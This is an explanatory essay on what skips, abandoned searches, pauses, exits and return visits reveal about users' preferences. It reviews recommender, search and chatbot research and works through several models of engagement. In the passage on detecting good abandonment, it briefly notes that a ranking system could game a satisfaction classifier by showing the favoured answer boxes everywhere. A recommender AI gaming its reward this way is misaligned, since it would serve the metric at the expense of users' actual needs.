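Two benchmarks from 2026 have rules for how much a skip counts. GISTBench, by Fostiropoulos and colleagues, tests whether a language model can work out a person's interests from her viewing history. The model names an interest and cites videos as evidence. The interest passes if the evidence includes two explicit positive actions, three implicit ones, or one explicit and two implicit. It can still pass with up to three skips.

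The researchers compared the results with a survey of 593 real users and reported a correlation of 0.67, which is reasonable support for the benchmark as a whole. However, the ranking of the language models stayed stable when any threshold was changed by one, so the survey can't show that three is the right number of skips. The rule also counts only skips among the videos that the language model chose to cite.

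Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about single skips in *PersonaMem-v3*. They used the GISTBench data to build 200 simulated users with more than a million recorded acts, 63.8% of which were skips. In their system, a single skip never shapes a user's profile. If a user skips many similar items in a short time and the pattern is strong, the software records an explicit dislike. Any preference then needs support from the rest of the history, where an explicit act counts for one point and an implicit act for half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 points, or 100 acts, if it is implicit.

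Ignoring single skips is sensible, but emphasizing skips made within a short time is questionable, since these often come from the same mood. Skips spread over several days would be better evidence. A burst of skips in one simulated user's history may also have come from several people. To protect privacy, Fostiropoulos and colleagues pooled the actions of at least ten people with similar interests, shuffled them and drew each simulated user's history from the pool.

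### Predicting a skip without knowing a taste

A system can become very good at predicting skips while learning nothing about what a person likes. Take the invented listener from before, who dislikes 20% of songs and skips 44% overall. On one evening in five she is restless and skips everything, and on the others she skips 30%. If she has just skipped three songs by unrelated artists, the probability that this is a restless evening is

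0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 90%

After three skips, the probability that the listener will skip the next song is about 93%, up from 44%. The probability that she dislikes that song is still 20%, and it rises only to 21% if she skips it. The skips make it much easier to predict whether she will skip again, but they add almost nothing to what we know about her taste.

Meggetto trained a model to predict real skips of songs and examined which information it used. The model relied most on the listener's behaviour, such as the action that had started the current song, and less on the properties of the song and the context, such as the hour of the day.

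There is therefore much better evidence that skips help predict what a person does next than that they reveal what she values. The rise in thumbs-ups at Pandora comes closest to showing what listeners value, because a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement and not another skip. But listeners give it in the moment, and the new model may have increased thumbs-ups for other reasons. To find out whether skipping serves people, researchers need to ask them how they feel afterwards, preferably in an experiment that controls whether they can skip.

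### The boredom experiments

Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), ran seven studies with 1,223 participants. They suspected that people switch between videos, or fast-forward through them, to escape boredom, and that doing so makes them more bored. In all the studies, people rated their boredom, satisfaction, attention and sense of meaning from 1 to 7. Everyone went through both conditions, with a short unrelated task in between, except in Study 2, which asked people to imagine the situations.

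Study 1 tested whether boredom causes switching. The researchers gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of boring five-minute videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones, and let them skip to the next video whenever they liked. Average boredom was 4.16 with the boring set and 2.20 with the interesting set. People skipped a median of eight times with the boring set and four times with the interesting set (the means were 9.56 and 6.26). This is good evidence that content affects how often people skip. But going by the means, about four in ten skips came from the interesting set, even though the researchers had chosen the two sets to be as different as possible.

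The other six studies compared having the option to switch with not having it. The last column of the table gives the effect size d, the difference between the averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A plus sign means people were more bored when they could switch.

| Study | Participants | Material | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
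| 2 | 231 students | Imagined videos | 4.59 | 3.56 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 159 students | One video or seven | 3.26 | 3.72 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 166 students | A locked video or one they could fast-forward | 3.02 | 3.47 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 174 students | YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 | +0.16 |
| 6 | 178 adults | One article or seven | 2.57 | 2.58 | +0.01 |
| 7 | 175 adults | One video or fourteen | 2.38 | 2.40 | +0.01 |

In Study 2, students read descriptions of the situations that other students later experienced in Studies 3 and 4. They expected to be clearly less bored if they could switch, and 81% said they would choose to have the option. Those who expected the most boredom without that option were the most likely to want it.

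The students who watched the videos had the opposite experience. In Study 3 they had ten minutes with either one ten-minute video they couldn't skip or seven five-minute videos they could leave at any time. With the seven videos they were more bored, less satisfied (3.90 against 4.34) and less attentive, and they found the videos less meaningful. Study 4 gave similar results for fast-forwarding. In one condition students watched the first ten minutes of a 50-minute video with the controls locked, and in the other they had ten minutes with a 50-minute video and could move around in it. Satisfaction was 4.31 with the controls locked and 3.94 when students could use them.

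If a company had offered these students a choice, most would probably have picked the version that bored them more. Under the revealed-preference assumption, the company would have concluded that switching was better for them. But the differences were small, less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In Study 3, students who skipped through all seven videos weren't significantly more bored than those who skipped through fewer, though the comparison may have included too few people to detect a difference.

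In the more natural Study 5, students spent ten minutes using YouTube as they usually would and another ten minutes watching one video of their choice without skipping. Boredom was slightly higher when they used YouTube as usual, but satisfaction was nearly identical (5.17 and 5.19), and attention and meaning didn't differ significantly either. The difference in boredom was no longer significant in an analysis that included boredom at the start of the study and after the unrelated task. When asked why they had switched videos, 70% of the students who answered gave reasons related to boredom.

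Studies 6 and 7 recruited older and more varied groups online and found no overall difference in boredom between a single article or video and a selection of them. People were more bored by whichever came second, so the effects of the two orders cancelled out. One explanation is that everyone became more bored as the study went on. Tam and Inzlicht also consider a contrast effect, in which having had many options makes a single one harder to enjoy. In Study 7, people felt more strongly that they were missing other videos when they could switch (3.71 against 3.18), and those who had the selection first felt this more throughout.

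Comparing only the first condition that each person went through avoids order effects but halves the data. In that comparison, people with one article were less bored than people with seven (2.13 against 2.63), a barely significant difference. The difference for videos was in the same direction (2.04 against 2.30) but wasn't significant. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 872 people to detect an effect of that size.

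These results carry over only in part to a personalised feed. For Studies 3, 4, 6 and 7, the researchers used pilot tests to choose videos or articles so that none was noticeably more boring than the others. This isolates the effect of switching, but it also means that people who switched had little chance of finding anything better. In a personalised feed, the next video may well be better. Study 5 used YouTube, which personalises its recommendations, and its effect was the smallest of the three found among students. But those students spent about two minutes on average choosing the video they would have to stay with, and they may have been less bored by it because they had chosen carefully. When using YouTube as usual, they also opened a median of only two videos, far fewer than someone who swipes through a hundred short ones.

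The experiments also varied whether people could skip, not which videos they skipped. They are evidence about whether a session full of skipping is enjoyable, but they don't show whether any particular video deserved to be skipped. A student who leaves a documentary after a minute can be right that it is dull and still end up more bored than if she had been unable to leave.

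## When leaving or pausing means success or interest

A search without a click can be a success, because search engines now show the weather, share prices, phone numbers and exchange rates on the results page itself. Someone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella can read the forecast there and has no reason to click. For years, search engineers treated a search without a click as a failure, which was reasonable when the results page was only a list of links, each with a title and a snippet of text from the site.

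### Searches that end on the results page

*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) gave this kind of departure its name. It defined good abandonment as an abandoned search in which the results page met the person's need, so she had no reason to click or search again. The three researchers worked at Google and randomly sampled abandoned searches from a week of its logs in autumn 2008. They took 400 mobile and 400 desktop searches from each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

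The logs didn't record what users wanted, so the researchers read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The table gives the share of abandoned searches for which they said yes or maybe.

| Country | Mobile | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at what Google had returned. On average, its results page clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on mobile and 56% on desktop. It didn't answer a query about the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, for example, although the user wanted only one number.

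Li and colleagues meant the shares in the table as upper bounds, but a footnote in their paper shows that the shares could also be too low. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for the name of a team, IUPUI. The results page gave the name of the university, and he put the phone away satisfied. Their rules would have treated the query as a search for the university's website and ruled out good abandonment. The opposite error is also possible, since a person can overlook an answer that is on the page.

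Some failures may never appear in the log. Searches for local businesses made up 25.8% of potentially good abandonments on Chinese desktops, the largest group, but less than 3% on Chinese phones. Google often answered these searches poorly, and the researchers suggest that people on phones, where typing was slow, had stopped trying. If so, a low rate of abandonment for some kind of search can mean that people have given up on it.

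### Asking people why they left

In *Leaving So Soon?*, Diriye and colleagues (2012) asked people why they had just abandoned a search. According to Abualsaud's University of Waterloo dissertation on abandoned searches, 186 people at Microsoft installed a browser extension and searched as they normally would, and a short questionnaire popped up whenever they abandoned a search. An earlier survey had asked people to remember why they abandoned searches, which is hard to do for something so minor.

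| Reason for abandoning | Share |
|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the results | 41% |
| Satisfied, for example by an answer on the page | 31% |
| Thought of a better query before looking at the results | 13% |
| Search not important enough | 3% |
| Interrupted | 1% |
| Other | 10% |

Labelling every one of these searches a failure of the results would have been right 41% of the time. The satisfied share is close to the figure of about 30% that *Measuring and Predicting Search Engine Users' Satisfaction* (Dan and Davison, 2016) gives in its review of the research. This share isn't directly comparable with the Google shares, because the Microsoft study included searches that people gave up in order to try a better query, while the Google study left out any search that led to another within a day. That exclusion removes many dissatisfied people and so raises the share of good abandonment.

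The 1% for interruptions is probably too low. The questionnaire appeared on screen, and someone who has left to answer the door is the least likely to fill it in. The participants also worked at a software company and used a browser extension, so their answers are weak evidence about people searching on a bus. *What's interrupting your search?*, a diary study of mobile searching, cites earlier work in which lost connections and travel often made people postpone a search.

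### When an improvement increases abandonment

The mixture matters most when a company tests a change. Machmouchi explains in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* that Bing uses randomised experiments to decide what to ship, and that a results page users don't interact with is one of the hardest outcomes to interpret.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 700 of 1,000 searches lead to a click and 300 don't. Of the 300 people who don't click, 90 leave satisfied. The search engine then adds a box that answers the query directly. The box saves 200 people a click they would have made, and it satisfies 60 of the 210 who would have left unsatisfied.

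| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned searches | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, satisfied | 90 | 350 |
| Of these, unsatisfied | 210 | 150 |

The abandonment rate rises from 30% to 50% while the number of people who leave with nothing falls by more than a quarter. A company that tried to minimise abandonment would remove the box. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) set out to include good abandonment in search engines' measures, but this requires a way to recognise it without asking each person.

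### Recognising a satisfied departure

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) tried to tell from what people do with the screen whether they abandoned a search satisfied. They gave 60 people, most with a background in computer science, five small tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding the hair colour of a favourite celebrity. After each task, people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as satisfied. Of the 461 abandoned searches with complete data, 148 counted as satisfied.

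Their main features describe how people scrolled and what was visible while they did. One estimates how long a person spent reading an answer box. For each position of the screen, it multiplies the time spent there by the share of the screen that the box filled:

reading time = sum of (seconds at a position × share of the screen the answer filled)

If an answer fills half the screen for six seconds and a quarter of it for the next four, its reading time is 3 + 1 = 4 seconds. Dividing this by the visible size of the answer box avoids favouring large boxes. The adjusted reading time correlated with satisfaction, while more swiping and having more of the ordinary results in view correlated with dissatisfaction. Total time on the page had no significant relation to satisfaction, presumably because people linger both when they are reading an answer and when they can't find one. Nearly all these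 correlations were weak, at around 0.1, and the strongest was about 0.3.

The researchers trained a classifier on these features together with facts about the query and the session, such as the number of words and whether the person searched again. It labelled 75% of the abandoned searches correctly. The old practice of calling every abandoned search dissatisfied would have been right for 68% of them, but it would have found none of the satisfied people, whereas the classifier found 78% of them. The classifier was right 88% of the time when it labelled a search dissatisfied, but only 59% of the time when it labelled one satisfied.

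Part of this success comes from how the researchers labelled the data. People rated whole tasks, not single searches. If someone was satisfied with a task, Williams and colleagues marked her last search as satisfied and all earlier ones as dissatisfied. Any search that she followed with another was therefore labelled dissatisfied, and whether she searched again became the best single predictor. The screen features don't have this advantage, and a classifier using them alone was right 70% of the time. In a larger set of real searches, where hired judges guessed at satisfaction from screenshots, the full classifier reached 68%, against 55% for calling everything dissatisfied. The first two judges to see a search disagreed about it 27% of the time, so a classifier trained on their labels is unlikely to be very accurate.

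The researchers left out some features that the search engine controls, such as which kinds of answer box were on the page, although including them raised accuracy to 78%. If a weather box predicts satisfaction, a ranking system that learns from the predictions may start to show weather boxes to everyone. This would be reward hacking, which gets easier the more the classifier relies on features the company can change.

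On desktop computers, mouse movement gives a weaker signal. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020), in *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, trained a neural network on cursor paths from 107 abandoned searches to tell good abandonment from bad. Its best AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. They counted an abandonment as good if the person had noticed an information box on the page and found it useful, so a search answered only by an ordinary snippet counted as bad.

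The rest of the session also helps explain why people abandon a search, much as it helps explain skipped songs. Song and colleagues used features of the surrounding session to work out the reason in *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014). According to Abualsaud, their models did substantially better than the best earlier one on the same Microsoft data.

### Searches that end at an AI answer

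Since 2024, Google has shown a summary written by a language model above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 the participants made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced a summary.

| What people did next | With a summary | Without a summary |
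|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Many people must have got their answer and stopped, but the two columns contain different kinds of searches. Summaries appeared for 60% of queries that began with a word like "who" or "why" and for only 8% of queries of one or two words. Someone who types a full question often wants a fact, and might have stopped at the snippets even without a summary. To measure the summary's own effect, a researcher would have to show or hide it at random for the same searches. Pew Research Center also identified which searches had summaries by rerunning them in April, so it must have put some in the wrong column, though this would tend to make the two columns look more alike.

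"Ended" is defined broadly here, too. It covers anyone who left the browser for at least five seconds, including someone who glanced at a text message and came back. Li and colleagues had used a threshold of 24 hours.

How much can a missing click still show? By Bayes' rule, the probability that a search failed, given that nobody clicked, can't be higher than

P(failed) / P(no click)

even if every failed search ends without a click. Suppose 30% of searches fail, which is an invented figure. If people click on 60% of results pages, a missing click could raise the probability of failure to as much as 0.30/0.40 = 75%. On pages with an AI summary, people don't click in 91% of cases, so a missing click can raise it to 33% at most. The signal was already poor on Google's other pages, where the limit is 35%.

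A search without a click is stronger evidence of failure when the results page can't contain what the person wants. Li and colleagues gave the examples of free ringtones, which someone has to download, and job interview advice, which took more than a snippet to explain. A language model can now write the interview advice on the results page, so only the ringtone example still holds.

AI answers also add a case that the surveys weren't designed to detect. A person who believes a wrong summary will close the browser satisfied, and would say so if surveyed. Her leaving counts as good by her own rating, but the page hasn't met her need, and she may not find that out for a week, if ever.

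### What a pause can mean

Pausing is even harder to interpret than leaving, because the person may not have decided anything. The best evidence comes from recorded lectures, where thousands of students watch the same video and the software records every click.

In *Understanding In-Video Dropouts and Interaction Peaks in Online Lecture Videos* (2014), Juho Kim and colleagues analysed 862 videos from four courses on the teaching platform edX. They looked for moments when unusually many students pressed play, which in the middle of a video usually means that they had paused or jumped there. In a sample of 80 videos, 61% of these peaks came with a visual change, such as a switch from a slide to the lecturer. The researchers' possible explanations included students starting on new material, going back for something they had missed, or following a tutorial one step at a time. Students who pause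 a programming tutorial to type in the code, for example, are using the video as its maker intended.

A peak in pauses can rule out coincidence, which a single pause can't do. Suppose 2,000 students watch a lecture, and interruptions such as phones and doorbells make one in a thousand of them pause in any given second. That gives two pauses per second. If 60 students pause at the same second of the video, about 58 of them are reacting to it, so an engineer who picks one of the 60 at random can be 97% sure that the lecture caused the pause. She still can't tell whether that student was copying down a useful diagram or was confused. Kim and colleagues likewise took peaks as signs of interest and of confusion.

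Their findings on dropout fit the idea of good abandonment. Students were more likely to leave a video before the end when rewatching it than when watching it for the first time, and more likely to leave tutorials than lectures. Someone who reopens a video to check one formula has no reason to stay once she has found it. Dropout was also higher in longer videos, but this is harder to interpret because a longer video gives people more time to get bored, find what they came for or be interrupted.

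Nan Li, Kidziński and colleagues compared clicks with students' own judgements of difficulty in *How Do In-Video Interactions Reflect Perceived Video Difficulty?* (2015). Students tended to pause more often and for longer, and to slow the playback down, in videos they found harder. This is decent evidence that some pauses reflect effort, but it doesn't show that the students would have preferred an easier video. A platform that ranked videos lower for being paused would gradually fill up with undemanding lectures.

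When a student pauses a video, what she does next is better evidence of her reason than the pause itself. If she rewinds twenty seconds before going on, she probably missed or misunderstood something. If she also slows the video down, confusion is even more likely. Several pauses of similar length, with no rewinding, suggest that she is taking notes. Pauses caused by interruptions should occur at points unrelated to the video's content. If she pauses late in the evening and returns to the same spot the next day, she may have been tired.

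### A conversation that ends after one answer

The woman with red wine on her wool rug asked a chatbot for help, read one answer and wrote nothing more. Here are three ways her evening could have gone.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to remove a stain and doesn't reply to its answer. She may have blotted the stain with cold water, as the answer told her to, and it came out. The answer may instead have recommended a product she didn't own and told her to test it on a hidden corner first, so she closed the app and phoned her sister. Or the doorbell may have rung while she was still reading. A company that rewards continued conversation would score all three cases as failures.

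The user's question is a starting point for judging whether leaving means success, as it was for Li and colleagues. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce needs only one answer, so silence afterwards is a sign of success. If someone asks for help planning a dissertation and leaves after one reply, something has probably gone wrong or got in the way. A question about a stained rug falls somewhere between these cases, so leaving after one reply is harder to interpret.

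Screen features are likely to help less with chatbots than they do in search. Williams and colleagues could compare the time people spent on an answer box with the time they spent looking through the ordinary results. A chatbot's screen often shows only the answer, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Copying a passage from the answer would be a better sign, though people rarely need to copy an instruction as short as "use cold water."

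Later events can partly distinguish the histories. Suppose that, from the silence alone, the company estimates a 50% chance that the answer solved the problem, a 30% chance that she gave up and a 20% chance that something called her away. The table shows how likely each later event would be in each history, and how probable the company should consider each history after seeing that event. All the figures are invented.

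| What happens later | If solved | If she gave up | If called away | Solved / gave up / called away, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She writes in the same conversation within the hour | 5% | 5% | 50% | 18% / 11% / 71% |
| She asks the same question again the next day | 2% | 20% | 15% | 10% / 60% / 30% |
| She asks about something else a week later | 60% | 35% | 50% | 59% / 21% / 20% |
| She answers "yes" when the app asks whether the stain came out | 30% | 1% | 1% | 97% / 2% / 1% |

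Coming back a week later with a different question barely changes the picture, although companies count return visits as a sign of satisfaction. People return to a service that failed them once, because it is on their phone and has helped them with other things. The direct question works much better, but in this example seven in ten of the people whose rug is clean never answer it. (The 1% in the second column is for the woman whose sister knew what to do.)

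The table leaves out the event that would best identify the second history, her phone call to her sister, because the company can't see it. Someone else might have typed the same question into a search engine. People who give up on a service tend to leave the evidence outside its log, so a company that judges conversations by what happens next in its own app will undercount its failures. The kind of tracking that Pew Research Center's volunteers agreed to would record the search but not the phone call.

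A user who is called away may still succeed or fail later. Someone who asked how to clean wine off a rug may return an hour later, follow the answer still on the screen and clean the rug without typing anything more. Or she may find that the wine has dried and the answer no longer works. In tasks that take several search sessions, the end of a session is often only a break. *Stopped yet Completed* (2024) examines why people stop a session in the middle of such tasks.

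People usually leave a chatbot before they can know whether its advice was any good. Someone who asks how to get a stain out of a rug reads that she should use cold water, puts her phone down and fetches a cloth. At that point, even she can't tell whether the conversation was successful or useless. A rating at the end of the chat would record how convincing the answer sounded, so it is better to ask her the next morning, when the rug is dry.

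## A model in which impulse keeps people and reflection lets them leave

People may stay in an app because they want to or because they haven't got round to leaving, and the session log can look the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, in which a well-meaning company can see only how long its users stay.

### How a session works

A user goes through a feed one item at a time. After each item, an impulsive process acts first. If the item has hooked her, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it hasn't, a slower, reflective process takes over, and she leaves if she has had enough. Four numbers describe her session:

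- p is the probability that an item hooks her. The researchers call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more on reflection.
- v̄ is the average value of an item to her, on reflection, while she still wants more.
- W is the value of her outside option for the time that one item takes.

The session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. Since she has a 1 − q chance of having had enough after each item, the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W on each. After that, the items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her. This takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives the average session length T and the average net value S:

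E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She also decides on reflection whether to open the app, taking the unwanted part into account. If E[S] is negative, she doesn't open it and both numbers are zero.

Take two services with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
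| Service B | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A company that compared average session lengths would consider the services equally good, although B is worth nine times as much to its users. An engineer with the full record of session lengths could tell these two apart, because very short sessions are more common at B. But this doesn't work for every pair of services, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of each session length unchanged. With v̄ = 4, a service with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 and another with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 have the same distribution of session lengths, averaging six items, but sessions are worth 14 on the first service and 2 on the second.

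### More engagement, and then none

Suppose Service A makes its videos more moreish without changing anything else.

| p | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | She no longer visits (a visit would be worth −0.67) |

As p rises, the company sees sessions grow steadily longer until the user leaves. The turning point is p = 5/6, where a session lasts ten items and is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when only p changes, the level of moreishness that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

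Some moreishness can still be good for her if it comes with better content. If each item is worth 2 + p, more gripping videos are also more enjoyable on reflection. The net value of a session then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and sessions get longer too. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but their net value falls. It reaches zero at p ≈ 0.9, where sessions are longest, at 14.5 items.

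Session length can be a misleading measure of value even when impulse plays no part. The researchers' example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If the series lowers v̄ from 2 to 1.4 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions double from five items to ten, but their value falls from 5 to 4.

### What an exit shows

In this model, a person can leave only when no impulse is keeping her there and she has had enough. Every exit therefore shows that she was done, but continuing is much weaker evidence that she wanted more. In an average session on Service A, the user continues to another item eight times, and four of those times she would rather have left. On Service B, she also continues eight times, and she wants to each time.

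An exit doesn't show that the user was dissatisfied, since sessions on Service B also end in an exit and are worth 9. Nor does it show that anything was wrong with the last item. Suppose that half the videos on Service A hook people 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and that they are equally good otherwise. A user who has had enough leaves after 10% of the first half and 30% of the second, so the videos that hook people less often are three times as likely to be the last thing she watches. An engineer who treats exits as complaints will gradually remove those videos. Removing them raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, well past the point at which she stops visiting.

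The asymmetry between staying and leaving follows from the researchers' assumption that impulse only ever keeps people in the app. In life it also takes them out. A message arrives from another app, or a film has a slow opening and the viewer gives up on something she had been looking forward to. To allow for this, let r be the probability, after each item, that an impulse makes her leave whether or not she has had enough. The share of exits that come too early is then

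qr / (qr + 1 − q)

If r is 0.1 and q is 0.8, as on Service A, 29% of exits happen while she still wants more. If r stays at 0.1 but q is 0.95, as it might be for a good course that people want to continue for a long time, the share is 66%. Leaving a feed would then be decent evidence that someone was done, while leaving the course would more often be a mistake.

Swipes fit the model poorly because a swipe both rejects an item and prolongs the session. If the woman swipes past ten videos in a row, a system that scores items records ten negative signals, and one that measures engagement records that she is still there. Neither record shows whether she wanted to be in the app. In the basic model, the current item hooks her, but someone who swipes past a dull video is presumably drawn by the prospect of the next one.

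A second version of the model comes closer to this. The user sees previews of d items, and any of them can catch her attention. If each does so with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^d

With p = 0.2, showing one preview catches her 20% of the time and showing six catches her 74% of the time. More previews also give her better items to choose from, so the best number for her isn't always one. A company that chooses the number that maximises engagement will tend to show too many. Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case in which it shows too few, because a user with more choice can become pickier and leave sooner.

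### Signals from outside the session

If session length can't distinguish the services, a survey after each session would help. On Service A, a session is worth 1 on average whether it lasted three items or thirty, because with these numbers the extra wanted and unwanted items cancel out. On Service B, each extra item adds 1 to the session's value. If people's answers were roughly accurate, reported satisfaction would rise with session length on B and stay flat on A.

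The company can also test for moreish content by adding breaks. Suppose it replaces one video in ten with a pause of the same length, which has no value, doesn't tempt the user to keep watching and leaves her interest in the videos unchanged. On Service A, she now watches 7.3 videos per session instead of 9, and the value of the session rises from 1 to about 1.9. On Service B, she still watches 9, and the value falls from 9 to 8 because the pause wastes her time. A sharp drop in viewing after the company introduces breaks is therefore evidence that the content is moreish and that the breaks benefit users.

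The company can also count how many people come at all. A user visits if her outside option is worth less per item than the session's average, including the unwanted part:

W < [v̄ / (1 − q)] / E[T]

Take three users with outside options worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and keep v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8.

| p | Session length | Users who visit | Total items watched | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
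| 0.8 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 14 | 3 |

Average session length more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but only because the company is measuring the users who remain. Users with the best alternatives leave first, so those who stay may just lack a better alternative.

This evidence is only as reliable as people's forecasts of how long they will stay. The user in the model knows how long she will get stuck and stays away when the visit isn't worth it. A user who expects to watch five videos every evening but watches eleven would keep coming back to the version of Service A with p = 0.85.

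### Learning value from return visits

The model also treats visiting as all or nothing, whereas most people use an app more or less often depending on their experience with it. In *System-2 Recommenders*, the Meta researchers Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) proposed learning from the timing of visits. They assume that a moreish session makes someone likely to come back soon but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a valuable session lasts longer.

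They use a Hawkes process, a model of events in which each event makes further ones more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a person opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

where μ is her basic rate, the sum runs over all her past visits, and s is the time since each of them. α₁ is the number of extra visits that a session triggers directly, on average, through moreishness, and α₂ is the number it triggers through value. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with β₁ larger. Both α's depend on what she saw. The software represents each person by two vectors, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds valuable, and compares them with the vectors of the items in the session. Once it has estimated the two vectors from her visits, it can rank items by the second alone.

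This example uses β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as most of the researchers' simulations did, and measures time in days. It compares a moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with a valuable one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4).

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a moreish session | Extra visits per day after a valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

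Each session triggers half an extra visit in total and they differ only in timing, so a company that only counted returns would rate them equally. Agarwal and colleagues warn about this problem, since a company could maximise its number of daily users with content moreish enough to keep them coming back.

The researchers proved that, with enough data, their method recovers both vectors if the two effects fade at different speeds and the person has seen a wide enough variety of items. They also had to assume that what the app shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before. This assumption is hard to satisfy because real recommenders learn from every visit.

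They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model says. Ranking by the estimated value vector achieved the highest possible value. Ranking by a mixture of moreishness and value, which represented ordinary engagement, achieved little more than half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them, and the errors in both estimated vectors were very large.

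These results show that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes. The amount of data is also a problem. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated person. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which is more practical but again makes it hard to tell individual tastes apart.

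A more basic objection is that habit also makes people return. The mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the researchers interpret the slow one as value. If the woman opens the video app after dinner out of a two-year habit, the model may attribute this to her basic rate, μ, which would be harmless. But if each evening's viewing strengthens the habit a little, that effect fades slowly, and the software will record it as value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning to something that doesn't serve their goals. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention go together, and expect their method to be a better guide than engagement, on average. That is plausible for a service people use for many purposes, but less so where habits are strong. Kleinberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that habit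 may play a major role in overconsumption.

The opposite error happens when a service solves a problem for good, because the user then has one less reason to come back. An example is a chatbot that helps someone get wine out of a rug.

### Whether only the reflective self should count

All these calculations give the unwanted items a value of zero, although something about them appealed to her. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and the results depend heavily on this choice. If an unwanted video is worth half as much as her outside option, a session on Service A is worth 3 instead of 1. At p = 0.85, where she stops visiting, a visit becomes worthwhile if each unwanted video is worth only an eighth of the outside option, so an analyst who counted that pleasure would conclude that she was wrong to quit.

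Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticised this way of thinking before the model existed. They objected to behavioural economists treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argued that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its actions. Psychologists have explained many of the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

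A defender of the model could point out that psychology distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that the automatic processes evolved first and must once have worked without deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking may mainly assist them, so there is no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. They accept that a two-part model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but are more sceptical about using one to explain everyday inconsistencies.

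They illustrate the point with a man called Joe, who tends to pick whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. If Joe had perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, he would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but those facts might not settle which matters more to him. If they didn't, he would make no error by following his inclination, and he might keep picking whichever is more prominent.

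Calm judgement may vary as well, which is a problem for any test that asks what someone would choose when informed and unhurried. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch. Choosing a snack a week ahead is about as unhurried as such a choice can be, yet the workers' choices still depended on the time of day. Likewise, someone who plans her evening's viewing over breakfast may want something different than if she planned it at work.

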